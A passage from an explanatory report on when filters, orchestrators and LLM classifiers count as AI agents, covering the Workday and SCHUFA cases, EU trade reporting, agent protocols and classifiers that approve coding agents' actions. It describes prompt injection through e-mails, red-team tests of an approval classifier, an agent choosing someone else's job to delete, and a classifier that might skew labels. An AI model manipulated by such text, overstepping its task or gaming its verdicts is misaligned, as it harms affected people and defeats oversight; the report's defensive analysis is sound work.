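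The causal test for goal-directedness is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone accidentally swaps the two folders, so that high-scoring messages go to the applications inbox and the rest to quarantine. A filter that no longer learns would keep giving the same scores and fill the inbox with junk, so it fails the test.

The filter's training process may pass the test, depending on which effect the tester changes. Training adjusts the filter to reduce labelling errors, so if the error count had rewarded the opposite answers, training would have produced the opposite scores. But swapping the folders would probably make no difference, because people label a message by its content, not by where it ends up. Even a filter that kept learning from staff corrections could go on sending junk to the inbox, because each message staff marked as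 spam would raise the scores of similar messages, and high-scoring messages would now go to the inbox. Training would respond to the swap only if it rewarded the filter for getting the right messages to staff.

The filter also has delegated authority, because the administrator lets it withhold mail and can stop it from doing so. The orchestrator opens a case only for mail in the inbox, so a quarantined application has no case number, case-log entry or caseworker. This authority looks trivial in an access matrix, because the filter needs permission only to deliver messages. If the office's e-mail provider runs the filter on its own servers, the filter may not have an account in any of the office's systems, and a register based on access lists would miss it.

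The other filters give similarly mixed results:

| Filter | Runs without approval of each item | Would change its rule if its output had different effects | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed blocklist | Yes | No, though its administrator would change it | Block mail |
| Trained spam filter | Yes | No, once training stops | Quarantine mail |
| Applicant ranking | Yes | No, once training stops | Often none, unless the employer lets it reject people |
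| Credit score | Yes | No, once its formula is fixed | None, since the lender decides |

The credit score has the least authority of the four but may well do the most harm when it is wrong.

### Workday and the rejected applicants

Workday supplies software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the software from 2017 and, by his account, got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers for discrimination.

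The federal laws he relied on apply to employers, and define "employer" to include "any agent of" one. Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that these laws did not cover it. In July 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), allowed the main claims to proceed. Judge Rita Lin reasoned as follows:

1. An employer cannot escape these laws by handing its traditional functions to someone else. A third party that takes on such a function can be liable as the employer's agent.
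2. Rejecting candidates is one of those functions, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated it to Workday. According to the complaint, the software did not apply employers' criteria "in a rote way". It took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.
3. It makes no difference that software does the work. Earlier courts had looked at which function an employer delegated, not at how the agent carried it out.

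In one of those earlier cases, a company that administered retirement benefits used mortality tables that led to higher payments for men, and the court held it liable as an agent. Lin pointed out that, under Workday's argument, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

She also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using the tool do not know this, so they do not intend to discriminate. If the law does not cover the vendor, apparently nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

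Most software companies face little risk from this reasoning. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of a company whose e-mail service delivers the rejections. The employer may have discriminated more blatantly than anyone using Workday, but it chose the criterion itself.

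The agent in this case is Workday, not its program. Lin made this less clear by writing of delegating work to "an automated agent versus a live human one", but the defendant is a company that can owe duties and pay damages. The ruling is therefore compatible with the common-law position that software cannot be an agent. It was also only a decision about whether the lawsuit could continue, so Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. She dismissed his claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. She also dismissed his claim that it was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it found candidates for employers.

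### Whose criteria the software applies

Workday later argued that it did not recommend anyone, and the court addressed this in a second order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025). Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature extracts the skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and gives the employer a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin found that taking part in a decision covers more than rejecting someone automatically. An applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if the software never rejected anyone by itself.

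An applicant whom the software screened only by criteria the employer had selected would not count, because Workday would then be like the spreadsheet maker. That line may be hard to apply. Candidate Skills Match starts from the employer's job posting, but Workday's AI works out which skills the posting calls for and how well each applicant matches them. Mobley also alleged that another feature could detect that an employer disfavoured members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. If so, the bias would come from the employer without the employer ever having selected it as a criterion. Lin left open whether the software merely carried out employers' preferences, because that would depend on evidence.

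The order let Mobley notify other applicants over forty and invite them to join the age claim. In June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of the newer claims, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. One alleges that the software can exclude people based on "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in their employment history. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools do not make hiring decisions.

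Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November. In them, Workday asked Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim and to reject proposed classes that might include millions of applicants. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also argues that recruiters and managers at each employer choose whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

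Workday says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, both from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This could suggest that the features have little influence, although the comparison would not reveal a moderate effect because most job applications probably end in rejection or silence anyway. Lin has not ruled on these arguments, and the hearing is on 9 March 2027.

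### When a credit score is a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a rule about automated decisions. The leading case on it concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that said it never made such decisions. SCHUFA estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan from the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman the courts call OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong.

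SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act. OQ sued the authority in Wiesbaden, and the court there referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU).

Article 22(1) of the GDPR applies when three conditions are met:

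- There is a decision.
- It is based "solely on automated processing", which can include profiling.
- It has legal effects on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way.

SCHUFA's defence depended on the first condition. It argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The Wiesbaden court saw that accepting this argument would leave a gap, as the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) explains. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it because it lacked the information.

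The CJEU held in December 2023 that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to begin, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), that finding made the score a decision.

The ruling also means that having a bank clerk approve each refusal doesn't take the process outside Article 22. If the lender's refusal were the only decision, the clerk's approval might be enough, because the decision would no longer be solely automated. But under the ruling the score is the decision, and it is produced before the clerk is involved. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* similarly notes that people may have been involved at the banks, but they followed the scores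 in almost every case.

A company can therefore no longer escape Article 22 just by calling its score advice. Whether the score is only advice depends on what the recipients do with it. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* points out that the credit agency must comply, not just the lender. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the CJEU also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who have never objected.

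Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German law on scoring met the conditions for the second exception. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts, partly because that law regulates how others use a score, not how an agency produces it.

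The ruling leaves many cases unsettled. "Almost all cases" is clearly enough, but the test sets no percentage at which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score. A lender that refuses 60% of people with low scores might be drawing strongly on the scores or using them as one factor among several. The agency may not know which, because it does not see how each customer reaches its decisions.

### Filters on online platforms

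The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms and other intermediaries, avoids this problem by requiring disclosure whether or not software had the final say. It defines content moderation as covering activities "whether automated or not". Apart from some exemptions for small companies, platforms have these duties:

- When a platform removes a post or makes it less visible, it must generally send the author a statement of reasons. The statement has to cover whether software detected the post and what part automation played in the decision.
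- The platform sends a copy, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Each entry records whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. Platforms have filed billions of them.
- At least once a year, the platform publishes a report on its automated moderation, including its purposes and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The largest platforms must break down the accuracy figures by language.
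- If the author complains, qualified staff must supervise the outcome. The platform cannot leave it to software alone.

None of this requires anyone to decide whether a filter is an agent. Platforms record a list of banned words and a large language model in the same database field, and they are responsible for both. However, the categories are rough, and platforms classify their own decisions. "Partly automated" could describe a decision by a moderator who studies each post or by one who clicks through hundreds an hour.

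The law also exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content" (spam) from the statement of reasons. This is sensible, since detailed explanations would help spammers avoid the filter. But if a platform mistakes a genuine post for spam, it will probably not send a statement, because it does not know about the mistake, and the person who posted it may never find out either.

The benefits office has the same difficulty with quarantined applications. It is not an online platform, so the Digital Services Act does not require it to publish anything, but it could still measure its filter's errors. Suppose the filter quarantines 2,000 messages a month. A staff member reads a random 200 and finds three genuine applications, which suggests about 30 in the whole quarantine. Those 30 are only 1.5% of the quarantined messages, but if 1,000 people apply by e-mail each month, the filter is stopping about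 3% of their applications.

### How much the output counts

In the SCHUFA case, the weight lenders gave the credit score made it a decision, much more than the mathematics behind it. Even a traditional statistical model too simple to count as an AI system under the AI Act could therefore produce an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Mobley fits this pattern less neatly. In the 2025 order, Lin found that whether the software put older applicants at a disadvantage was a question common to the whole group, regardless of how much weight particular employers gave its recommendations. Her reasoning depended more on the function that employers had delegated and on whose criteria the software applied. She mentioned AI and machine learning mainly as part of the allegation that Workday's software made choices of its own. A scoring formula that Workday's staff had written by hand might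 well have led to the same result. Workday has most recently argued that recruiters make the real decisions, in an attempt to make the weight employers give the recommendations matter more.

If legal status depends on reliance, the same filter can have a different status at two organisations, or at one organisation in different years. The office's spam filter probably falls outside Article 22 even if nobody ever opens the quarantine. A missed deadline can affect someone significantly, but the GDPR's preamble describes decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" of someone, and a spam filter evaluates messages.

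A fraud score would be much closer to the SCHUFA case. Suppose the office buys one that its supplier calls advisory, and caseworkers refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with high scores. They may be following the score blindly, or the score may be accurate and they would have refused the same people anyway. The office could find out by hiding the score in a random sample of cases. If caseworkers then refused only 60 of every 100 comparable applicants, the score would be changing the outcome for more than a third of the people it flagged.

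## Is an orchestrator an agent?

Unlike a filter, which stops or ranks a case, an orchestrator chooses which component handles it next. AI developers often call an orchestrator an agent only if a language model makes that choice. EU financial law has dealt with similar software since 2018 and uses different tests for different purposes. A program that only picks a destination for an order is not engaged in algorithmic trading under that law, but it may still need its own identifying code in the records. The benefits office could also use different tests for different purposes, because even an orchestrator with fixed rules passes on the permissions that other components use.

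### Three kinds of orchestrator

A fixed workflow follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. If the office's orchestrator works this way, anyone who can read its code can see every possible route between the AI agent, the classifier and the caseworkers' queue.

A controller starts from a desired state instead of a list of steps. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, relies on controllers. Suppose an administrator declares that three copies of an AI agent should be running. A controller keeps counting the copies. If one crashes, the controller starts another, and if there is one too many, it stops one. Nobody planned the sequence of starts and stops, but the controller follows a fixed rule.

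A model-driven orchestrator uses an LLM to break the work into steps and assign them. If an applicant reports a new job and a new address, the LLM might have one AI agent check the income and another check the address. It might then request a second search if the first finds two people with the same name.

*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) compares orchestrators to operating systems for AI agents and notes that newer frameworks increasingly combine workflow engines, schedulers and controllers trained by reinforcement learning. An office that buys an orchestrator may therefore have to ask the supplier which component produces each decision.

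### Workflows and agents

The usual distinction between workflows and agents comes from a December 2024 essay by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic. In a workflow, LLMs work together in a pattern that programmers defined in advance. In an agent, LLMs "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The software developer Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, praised the essay for giving a clear definition and using it throughout, when most people who talk about agents assume that everyone shares their definition.

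The test is fairly easy to apply to the office's fixed orchestrator, which is a workflow even though one component it calls is an agent. It is harder to apply to a model-driven orchestrator. Schluntz and Zhang include "orchestrator-workers" among their workflow patterns, although a central LLM chooses and assigns the subtasks. The programmers fix only the overall cycle of planning, delegating and combining results. An LLM that plans and assigns work is therefore not necessarily an agent under the original essay's classification.

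A later guide, Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, draws the same contrast between workflows that follow "predefined code paths" and agents that control their own decisions as they run. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) instead distinguishes them by what triggers them. On its account, a workflow runs only when a user prompts it, while an agent acts without specific permission or prompting, for example by monitoring a customer's account and sending marketing messages.

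These tests can give opposite answers. The office's fixed orchestrator starts whenever an e-mail arrives, so it looks more like an agent to Hacker and Holweg than to Schluntz and Zhang. An LLM that plans a complicated investigation only when a caseworker asks for one would be a workflow for Hacker and Holweg, however freely it chose its steps. The British regulators in the DRCF avoid choosing between agent and workflow by using a scale of autonomy. The scale's "operator" tier covers systems that handle "bounded workflows" from start to finish once someone has authorised them, and the examples of current use include "workflow agents" that process expense claims.

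### One order on the stock market

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to trading venues.

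ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, distinguishes pure order routing from algorithmic trading. A pure router picks the venue and leaves the order unmodified. Software that splits an order, or redirects the unfilled part to another venue, is managing the order, so its use counts as algorithmic trading. ESMA (2016) also decided that a firm does not trade algorithmically if it only passes a client's order to another firm that does.

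Supervisors in different countries had applied the rules differently, so ESMA (2026) issued a briefing in February to make supervision more consistent. Under the briefing, trading counts as algorithmic if an algorithm determines even one parameter of an order, unless it does so only for routing or post-trade processing. Trading does not count as algorithmic if the algorithm only informs a trader of an opportunity and the execution is not algorithmic either. *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), from the law firm blog Regulation Tomorrow, summarises the definition in much the same way.

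This test depends little on how sophisticated the software is. A few lines of code that choose when to send an order can make the trading algorithmic, while an LLM that reads thousands of company reports and recommends a share to a trader does not.

The rules on reporting trades, by contrast, are meant to help regulators investigate market abuse. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), which Britain kept when it left the EU, sets out 65 fields for each report, two of which can identify either a person or an algorithm. Field 57 records who or what within the firm made the investment decision, and field 59 does the same for the execution. According to the preamble, algorithms as well as people "may be responsible for market abuse". A companion regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), likewise distinguishes algorithms that decide what to buy or sell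 from those that execute the order.

Suppose a trader at an investment firm wants to buy 10,000 shares for the firm itself. The report would depend on how much she leaves to software:

| | She sets the terms and a router picks the venue | She picks the share and an algorithm slices the order | An algorithm also picks the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic trading? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Field 4, executing firm | The firm | The firm | The firm |
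| Field 7, buyer | The firm | The firm | The firm |
| Field 57, investment decision | The trader | The trader | Code of the decision algorithm |
| Field 59, execution | Code of the router, or the trader | Code of the execution algorithm | Code of the execution algorithm |

The router has two possible entries in field 59 because the reporting regulation covers any person or algorithm that chooses the venue or sets other conditions of the execution. Here the router chose the venue and the trader set the price. When a person and an algorithm are both involved, the firm must name whichever was primarily responsible, using criteria it set beforehand. A router can therefore fall outside the definition of algorithmic trading and still need a code. A router that leaves orders unmodified may not need the same controls as a trading algorithm, but an investigator may still want to know why an order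 went to a particular exchange.

When an algorithm makes both decisions, neither field contains a person's name. The report still identifies the firm by its legal entity identifier, a standard code for organisations. The buyer can never be an algorithm. Two other fields, which give the country of the branch that supervises the responsible person, do not apply when an algorithm was responsible.

The firm must give each set of code or trading strategy its own identifier, use that identifier consistently, and never reuse it for another. For software used in algorithmic trading, firms must also record who made and who approved each material change, so investigators can trace the algorithm to a person. A newer EU regulation for crypto-asset firms, reproduced by Springlex (2025), similarly requires firms to record the person or algorithm primarily responsible for a trade.

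An algorithm can nevertheless go unreported when another company supplies it. ESMA (2020) considered a firm, A, that trades through an execution algorithm belonging to another firm, B. A must report its own person or algorithm that was primarily responsible for using B's algorithm, and must leave out the code that identifies B's algorithm, which appears in B's report. A's report stays the same even if B is not an investment firm and has no duty to report. The algorithm that chose the times and prices then presumably appears in no report, and a regulator would have to ask A about it.

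### Agents behind a tool call

Two protocols have become common ways to connect AI agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, links an AI application to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in 2025, links AI agents to one another.

If the office's orchestrator used MCP, it would first request a server's list of tools. Each entry has the tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The orchestrator might then call a tool named "update-income" with a case number and a figure, and the server would return a result or an error.

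With A2A, the AI agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its name, skills, address and the way callers must authenticate. The orchestrator sends the agent a message, and the agent can open a task with its own ID. The agent then reports the task's status, such as "working" or "completed". It can also report that it needs more input and wait for an answer.

The protocols therefore distinguish tools from agents by the kind of exchange involved. A tool takes specified inputs and returns a result, whereas an agent accepts a piece of work and may ask questions in return. But neither protocol can verify what is behind the interface. A developer can easily wrap an AI agent as an MCP tool, and could also give an ordinary script an agent card.

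If the supplier had wrapped the office's AI agent as a tool called "process-application", the orchestrator's log would show that it called this tool at 10:42 and received the answer "income updated". An investigator reading that entry after the wrong record changed would have no reason to suspect that an LLM had chosen between two people with the same name. The agent's searches would appear only in its own log, if it kept one. With A2A, there would have been a record of an agent's name and a task number, and the agent would have had an obvious way to ask which claimant had written, through A2A's status messages.

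*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a partial remedy called an agent gateway, which sits between AI agents and the systems they call. The gateway limits each caller to the permissions it needs and links the records of related calls. If the orchestrator's call to the AI agent and the agent's calls to the case database all passed through one gateway, the log could show them as parts of a single case. But a gateway cannot record calls that bypass it. If the AI agent ran and searched on the supplier's servers, the office would still see only one tool call, much as a regulator sees only firm A.

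### Oversight at the orchestration layer

Hacker and Holweg argue that oversight should shift towards the orchestration layer, because interactions between AI agents create new risks of misalignment. They list eight tasks that orchestration can include:

- breaking a large request into subtasks
- choosing an agent for each subtask
- keeping a shared memory
- resolving conflicts between agents
- checking the quality of their output
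- pausing for human approval
- sending easy work to cheaper models
- recovering from errors

An orchestrator that is itself an AI agent can spread a mistake much further than the agents it supervises. If the office's AI agent misreads one e-mail, one record may be wrong, but if a model-driven orchestrator wrote into its shared memory that the oldest record is usually the right one, every agent below it could start picking the wrong people. The office could also have prevented the original error most easily at the orchestration level, by pausing for a caseworker whenever a search returned two claimants with the same name.

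Their legal proposals are more cautious than this argument suggests. They consider adding a category to the EU AI Act for general-purpose agents that many organisations build on, with LLM-based orchestrators as one of three examples. The main argument for it is that dealing with a shared risk once, at its source, costs less than making every organisation deal with it separately. The category could also cover orchestrators built on models below the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, which is 10²³ calculations during training. These orchestrators could otherwise escape the duties for general-purpose models even if they were just as dangerous as those built on larger models.

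Against reform, they point out that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, whose provider may already have to assess it. Additional duties would burden small companies, and laws on cybersecurity and product liability already cover part of the problem. They conclude that there is "no major urgency" for reform. None of their six proposals is specifically about orchestration. The closest is a mandatory schedule of human oversight for autonomous agents in high-risk uses, with minimum review intervals and written records of what reviewers found.

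*Beyond Task Success* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on the orchestration layer alone. Orchestration coordinates routing, delegated identities, tool permissions and approvals in a running system, so people often mistake it for the entire system of safeguards. But it can enforce only requirements that can be checked with the information available at that moment. The office's orchestrator can check that the classifier returned "allow" for a proposal, but someone has to review many cases together to find out whether the classifier wrongly allows one proposal in fifty, or whether its mistakes mostly affect people with common surnames.

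The case for supervising orchestrators is stronger than the case for treating them as agents. Hacker and Holweg mainly have LLMs in mind, but a fixed workflow can also assign tasks to agents, keep shared records and determine when the system waits for a person. An orchestrator is worth supervising because of its place in the system, whether a person or a model chose the steps.

### The three criteria and the office's orchestrator

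If autonomy means acting without approval, the office's orchestrator is highly autonomous in both its fixed and its model-driven form, because nobody confirms each handover. Only the model-driven form also chooses how to carry out its task.

A person can also be the orchestrator. Safin and Balta describe a "supertool", software that can update records or send formal notices, but only when a human operator triggers each step. They consider this arrangement practical even under strict rules. If a fixed workflow replaced the operator, the software would keep the same powers, but nobody would decide when to use them. A very simple orchestrator can therefore greatly increase the autonomy of the system around it.

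The causal test for goal-directedness is whether the orchestrator would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone misconfigures the caseworkers' queue so that every proposal placed in it takes effect immediately. The fixed orchestrator would keep sending doubtful proposals there, so it would fail the test. A controller would also fail. If the command to start a copy of the AI agent stopped one instead, the controller would count too few copies, repeat the command and shut down the rest, like the thermostat connected to a cooling unit.

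A model-driven orchestrator might do better. If it read an error report about the queue, it could hold back the doubtful proposals or e-mail a caseworker. It could then reasonably be called an agent, but only if it both learned of the fault and acted on it. The office would benefit from testing this on invented cases, whatever it decided to call the orchestrator.

Delegated authority doesn't distinguish a rule-based orchestrator from an LLM-based one, because both may open cases and start or stop the AI agent. If the office counted agents by authority, the orchestrator would be an agent whether it ran on rules or an LLM.

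### The component that passes on permissions

A fixed orchestrator may need better protection than the AI agent. Suppose the AI agent receives a token that lets it change one case for ten minutes. A thief who copied that token could alter one person's record, but one who stole the orchestrator's key could keep requesting tokens for any case, or start the AI agent on a fake e-mail.

The orchestrator also carries each proposal to the classifier and brings back the label. Unless the database required the classifier's signature, someone who controlled the orchestrator could report "allow" for a proposal the classifier never received. Rules that narrow authority along a chain would not help much, because the orchestrator is at the start of the chain and vouches for the original details.

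None of these attacks depends on an LLM, so a register limited to AI agents could leave out the component whose key gives access to the most records. Giving the orchestrator a strong identity might mean keeping its private key in hardware that never releases it, storing its log where the orchestrator cannot edit it, and requiring two people to approve any change to the routing rules.

A model-driven orchestrator needs the same protection, but protecting the key would not stop hidden instructions in an e-mail from causing the LLM to request a token for someone else's case. A fixed orchestrator that reads only case numbers and labels cannot be manipulated this way. It may also be small enough to test completely, as Anderson's panel required of a reference monitor in 1972.

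The office could have an LLM plan the work without giving it the key that could open every case. The LLM would propose the next step, and a small fixed program, the only component with that key, would check the proposal against a list of permitted steps before requesting a token. An agent gateway could do the same job. The LLM would still need a name, so that the log showed which component had proposed the step.

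## Is an LLM-based classifier an agent?

By most of the 2026 definitions, the benefits office's classifier is not an agent, because it returns a label and leaves the action to other software. But that label can determine whether someone's payment changes, and developers disagree about what to call software whose output decides whether an action goes ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI both use an LLM to approve their coding agents' actions, but Anthropic calls it a classifier and OpenAI calls it a reviewer agent.

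### From policy to label

A trained spam filter learns from labelled examples and never reads the rules that people followed when they labelled them. An LLM-based classifier reads the rules themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two freely available models that take a written policy and an item, and return a conclusion with their reasoning. In the benefits office, a classification could work as follows:

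1. The orchestrator sends the LLM a policy, such as "Refer any change if it is unclear which claimant wrote", together with the applicant's e-mail and the AI agent's proposal.
2. The LLM compares the proposal with the policy, often by writing out its reasoning first.
3. It ends its reply with one of the permitted labels.
4. An ordinary program finds the label in the reply and passes it to the orchestrator.

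Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes software that instructs the model to end its response with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE" and converts that word into a verdict for other programs.

The office could change such a policy in an afternoon, whereas a trained classifier would need new examples and retraining. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate, and that reasoning is slow and takes a lot of computing power. It therefore often uses a small trained classifier to pick out content that needs a closer look. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all computing power in some of its launches.

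Developers use these classifiers to screen users' prompts and models' answers. They also use LLMs as "judges" to grade other models' work, with mixed results. In one case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge failed an AI agent for not flagging a stray punctuation mark. A human expert concluded that the judge had given a typo more weight than a three-year commercial commitment. The benefits office uses its classifier in a third way, to approve an AI agent's proposed actions or refer them to a person.

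### Classifiers that approve actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a second model reviews actions that the user would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out the order of checks, which has some exceptions:

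1. The user's own rules come first. A "deny" rule blocks a matching action before the classifier sees it.
2. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the project folder without a review.
3. The classifier reviews almost everything else. By default it blocks actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage and sending sensitive data to outsiders.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code receives a reason and can look for another way.
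5. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic's policy is written in plain language and separates rules that always block an action from rules that the user can override by asking for that exact action. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise Claude Code to overwrite the project's shared history, but a direct instruction to overwrite it can.

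An example in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* closely resembles the case of the wrong record. A user said "cancel my job", and the AI agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this, because the job might belong to someone else. Its policy treats anything the AI agent chose itself as unauthorised until the user confirms it. Under a similar policy, the office's classifier would have referred any proposal in which the AI agent, rather than the applicant, had supplied the record number. That would have prevented the error, but caseworkers would have had to check every case in which the applicant forgot to quote a number.

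OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and must request approval for actions outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a second Codex agent with a narrower job can decide these requests. This reviewer sees the results of earlier searches and commands, and can run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. In the paper's illustration, Codex takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 need review. The reviewer denies seven, and Codex finds a safer way to continue in four of those cases.

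There is good evidence that people often miss dangerous actions when reviewing approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and each saw one clearly dangerous command among the approval requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after fifty or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, given the size of the gap, a benefits office should not assume that a caseworker's approval is a safer check than a classifier.

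### Not an agent, but usually an AI system

Without tools, the classifier falls outside both CAISI's definition and the IETF draft's. It probably also falls outside the project proposed by Booth and colleagues, which excludes LLM-only designs, because the classifier receives a policy and a proposal but fetches nothing itself.

The European Commission expects an AI agent to execute actions, which an LLM-based classifier does not do. The classifier is still likely to be an AI system under the EU AI Act, or part of one. An LLM alone is a model, but it usually becomes part of a system once it has an interface, such as the one the orchestrator uses to send proposals and receive labels.

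Either way, the office could have duties regarding software that helps determine whether a benefit is reduced, even if the software has no tools.

### One label, two arguments

The classifier runs without anyone's approval, but it cannot choose which proposals to examine, open another record or suggest a different income figure.

The office's classifier would have more influence if it also gave reasons. OpenAI's reviewer returns a written rationale, which Codex can use to choose its next step. In most sessions, Claude Code receives only the name of the rule its classifier applied. If the office's classifier could write "try the other claimant", it would help direct the AI agent's work.

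According to Kenton and colleagues, the causal test for goal-directedness works even for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, so a classifier with only two labels could still be an agent. The test is whether the classifier would choose its labels differently if their effects changed, for example if a programming error made "refer" put a change into effect and "allow" send it to a caseworker.

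One argument is that the classifier fails the test because its weights are frozen and nothing in its input reveals the error. It therefore keeps labelling doubtful proposals "refer", and they all take effect.

The other argument is that an LLM, unlike a spam filter, can represent the consequences of its label. If it were told about the reversal, it might label doubtful proposals "allow" so that a caseworker would see them. As with the AI agent, this could count as adapting or merely as a fixed model responding to a different input.

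Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, found that frozen judge models changed some verdicts when told their consequences, but not consistently in the direction expected from the stakes. The models were therefore sensitive to stated consequences, but this is weak evidence that they chose verdicts to bring about a particular outcome.

The office has good reason to want its classifier to fail the test, since a label is useful if it describes the proposal. If the classifier returned "allow" more often because it had learned that the caseworkers' queue was long, its labels would no longer reflect the policy.

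### From advice to a veto

The classifier's authority depends on what other software does with its label:

| Output | What happens next |
|---|---|
| A conclusion from gpt-oss-safeguard | The developer decides whether to use it at all |
| Auto mode flags work that a subordinate AI agent has finished | The main agent still gets the report, with a warning attached |
| The office's classifier returns "refer" | A caseworker decides |
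| Codex's reviewer denies an action | The user can approve one retry, which the reviewer can deny again |
| Auto mode applies a rule that always blocks | The user must leave auto mode or run the command personally |
| The office's classifier returns "allow" | The change takes effect |

Auto mode appears twice because the same classifier can stop some actions and only comment on others. In the benefits office, "refer" only passes the decision to someone else, though it sounds like the more powerful label. "Allow" is effectively final because nobody looks at the proposal afterwards.

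### Compared with a reference monitor

A classifier with a veto does much the same job as a reference monitor, which must always run, resist tampering and be small enough for people to analyse completely.

A classifier can meet the first requirement if the software around it takes no action without a verdict. Claude Code blocks an action that requires review if the classifier doesn't return a verdict. The developers of both coding products chose to let many routine actions through without review, but the benefits office could send every proposal to its classifier.

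The second requirement is harder to meet because a classifier reads text written by the parties it judges, such as an applicant's e-mail or an AI agent's proposal, and that text can mislead it. An organisation can still protect the policy text and settings. Anthropic's classifier, for instance, ignores settings stored in a project's own folder, since a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own exceptions.

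Nobody can meet the third requirement for a large language model today, so developers test their classifiers with simulated attacks instead. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did this for auto mode, and after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. These tests are useful for finding faults, but as Anderson pointed out in 1972, a system's security is still "unknown" after a team of attackers fails to break into it. Trębacz and colleagues likewise do not expect reviewers like theirs to provide deterministic guarantees.

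The office might hope to compensate by asking three classifiers and following the majority. If each were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right in 97.2% of cases:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that LLM judges' errors are not independent, so majority voting does not reliably help. In the paper's statistical model, a correlation of 0.5 between the classifiers' errors would reduce the majority's accuracy to about 91%, hardly better than a single classifier.

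A classifier can still catch errors that a reference monitor cannot, such as a change to the wrong record, because it can compare the proposed change with the e-mail that prompted it. The office would therefore do best to use fixed rules for what must never happen, such as the AI agent changing bank details, and the classifier for questions that require judgement. Anthropic recommends a similar division, with "deny" rules for actions that must never run.

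### What its identity has to record

The name "case-classifier" would show which program returned a label but wouldn't explain the label, because the office can change how the program decides without changing its name or key. Booth and colleagues ask what information an AI agent's identity should contain, and the same question applies to a classifier. The record should cover at least four things.

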